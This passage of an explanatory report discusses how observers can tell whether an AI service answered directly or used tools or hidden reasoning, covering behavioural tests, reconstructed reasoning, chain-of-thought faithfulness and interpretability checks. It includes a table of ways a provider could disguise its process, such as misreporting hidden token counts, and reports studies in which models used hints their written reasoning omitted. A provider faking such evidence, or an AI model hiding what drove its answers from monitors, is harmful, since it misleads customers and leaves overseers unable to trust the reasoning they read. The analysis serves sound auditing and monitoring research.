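Observers can also change the question and compare the effects. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* to test twelve language models against a theory of how people shop. According to the theory, a shopper who regards jam as a luxury gives more weight to its quality and less to its price. The researchers offered the models a standard and a premium version of each product, with a description that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase.

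All twelve models chose the premium version more often when the purchase sounded like a treat, as people do. This is consistent with the theory that treat wording makes buyers less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, but the ten models tested further mostly didn't show both changes. When the researchers varied price and quality separately, both predicted changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and description. In 12%, both changes went in the opposite direction.

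Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments, is a similar case. It predicts people's behaviour in new experiments better than models designed for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues cite later tests in which it often still matched people's usual choices after researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading. People presumably need the instructions to know what to do, so Centaur probably reached the same choices by a different process.

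Delaying a web page or altering a calculator's result can separate processes in the same way.

Knowing what resources each process needs can rule out some processes without an experiment. For example, a reply may arrive too fast for the model to have generated a long chain of intermediate steps. None of these methods defeats the argument in general, because two processes could still match under every change an observer can make, and Block designed his machine to do so. But in practice, someone who proposes such a match should explain how the service achieves it and what resources that takes.

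### What a provider could disguise

A provider that wanted to mislead its customers could make the distributions more similar. How well it could do this depends on the evidence and the process it wants to imitate. In this table, "assisted" means the model used a tool or hidden reasoning.

| Evidence | Making a direct answer look assisted | Making an assisted answer look direct |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the answer | Easy: add steps or citations | Easy: remove them |
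| Accuracy on hard questions | Impossible beyond what the model can do unaided | Easy: add mistakes |
| First-token delay | Easy: wait | Possible only if the assistance is fast |
| Hidden token count | Easy if nobody audits it: report a larger number | Easy if nobody audits it: report zero, and lose the revenue |
| Planted value in the answer | Impossible if only a tool can reach the value | Easy: leave the value out, though the answer is then incomplete |
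| Visit to a new page on the observer's website | Possible: fetch the page and ignore it | Impossible if the answer needs the page's contents |

A process with more resources can usually imitate one with fewer, because it can wait, leave things out or make deliberate mistakes. A process with fewer resources would need an ability it lacks to imitate one with more. Evidence is therefore strongest when the provider could fake it only by doing what it is meant to show, such as using a tool. For example, a service has to obtain a newly planted value from some source before it can return it.

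A provider could run a tool, discard the result, and still pass many tests of whether the tool ran, so a genuine receipt or a recorded visit doesn't show that the answer used the result.

Buffering and caching can also produce misleading traces, so an observer who finds one shouldn't conclude that the provider was being dishonest.

### Reasoning reconstructed from an answer

Researchers have trained models to take a question and its final answer and write reasoning that could connect them. This reasoning is better understood as one possible path to the answer, even though it can read like a record of what the answering model did.

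*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports a test in which the reconstructions had a word-overlap score of about 53 out of 100 with the real reasoning. The score balances the share of the reconstruction's words that appear in the original against the share of the original's words that appear in the reconstruction. Two texts about the same problem would share many words even if they used different methods. Real reasoning can also contain backtracking and dead ends, which are the most useful evidence for detecting several drafts, but the reconstructions typically move straight towards the answer.

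Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, tested whether reasoning reconstructed from an answer reflected the model that wrote the answer. A judge model received one model's real reasoning and two reconstructions, one based on that model's answer and the other on a different model's answer to the same problem. Both answers reached the same result. The judge preferred the matching reconstruction about 57% to 65% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no preference.

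The wording of an answer therefore contains some information about the reasoning that usually accompanies it, such as its strategy or notation. But the preference was modest, and Shen and colleagues state that the experiment doesn't show that the model's actual reasoning process was recovered.

A method that receives only the question and answer can't distinguish two runs that gave the same answer. This mathematical limit applies equally to PALACE's predictions of token counts. In general, processing a trace can't increase the total variation distance between two processes. A reconstruction may help a person notice clues already in the answer, but it can't add evidence about the particular run.

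### Would the private reasoning settle it?

If a provider published a model's hidden reasoning, that would answer some questions about how the model produced its answer. If the published text is genuine and the model wrote it before the answer, the answer wasn't direct. The text might also contain abandoned drafts, or a result that could only have come from a tool. A complete execution log would be better evidence of which tools ran.

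Publishing a model's written reasoning would not show whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation behind the answer. According to Richardson and colleagues' summary of the evidence, written reasoning is often unfaithful, and larger models can be less faithful than smaller ones. Eftekharizadeh cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models used a hint but their written reasoning mentioned it in only a minority of cases.

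Faithfulness also varies between models, as the swap test suggested, so dismissing all written reasoning would be wrong. Richardson and colleagues expect faithfulness to depend largely on how developers train a model. Evidence about one model's reasoning may therefore not apply to its successor.

Reasoning that is incomplete or partly false can still be useful for monitoring. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to detect something specific, such as a tool call or an attempt to deceive. Suppose a model mentions a hint 40% of the time when it uses one and never mentions a hint otherwise. A mention would prove that the model had used the hint, but silence would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.6. A reader who started at a 50% probability of hint use would lower it to about 38% after finding no mention.

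A reader would need a separate detection rate for each kind of behaviour, because a high rate for tool calls wouldn't guarantee a high rate for hints. Some computation, such as the kind filler tokens allow, may leave nothing in the text to detect.

A model's internal activity provides more evidence, but researchers can misread that too. Eftekharizadeh examined the internal activity of the models that had followed the false expert, to see whether the expert's opinion affected their explanations. In one test, copying activity from the answering stage into the explanation stage moved a measure of the model's next-word predictions by 0.194. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. The copied activity had an effect, but the effect hardly depended on which option the expert had named.

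In another test, on Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern of activity that identified the expert's chosen option very accurately. Removing the pattern changed the model's next-word predictions by only about 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice did. Patterns fitted with scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of that small effect. A comparison with random patterns of similar shape would not have revealed this problem.

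A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the study's standard in one test, but the changes to the pattern under study were about three to twelve times as large as those in the comparisons, so their size could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats the influence of the expert's opinion on the explanations as "not established". The models were small and explained their answers only after giving them, so the results don't measure how faithful hidden reasoning is in larger models. They do show that someone with full access to a model still needs to compare rival explanations, much as an outsider does when working from text and delays.
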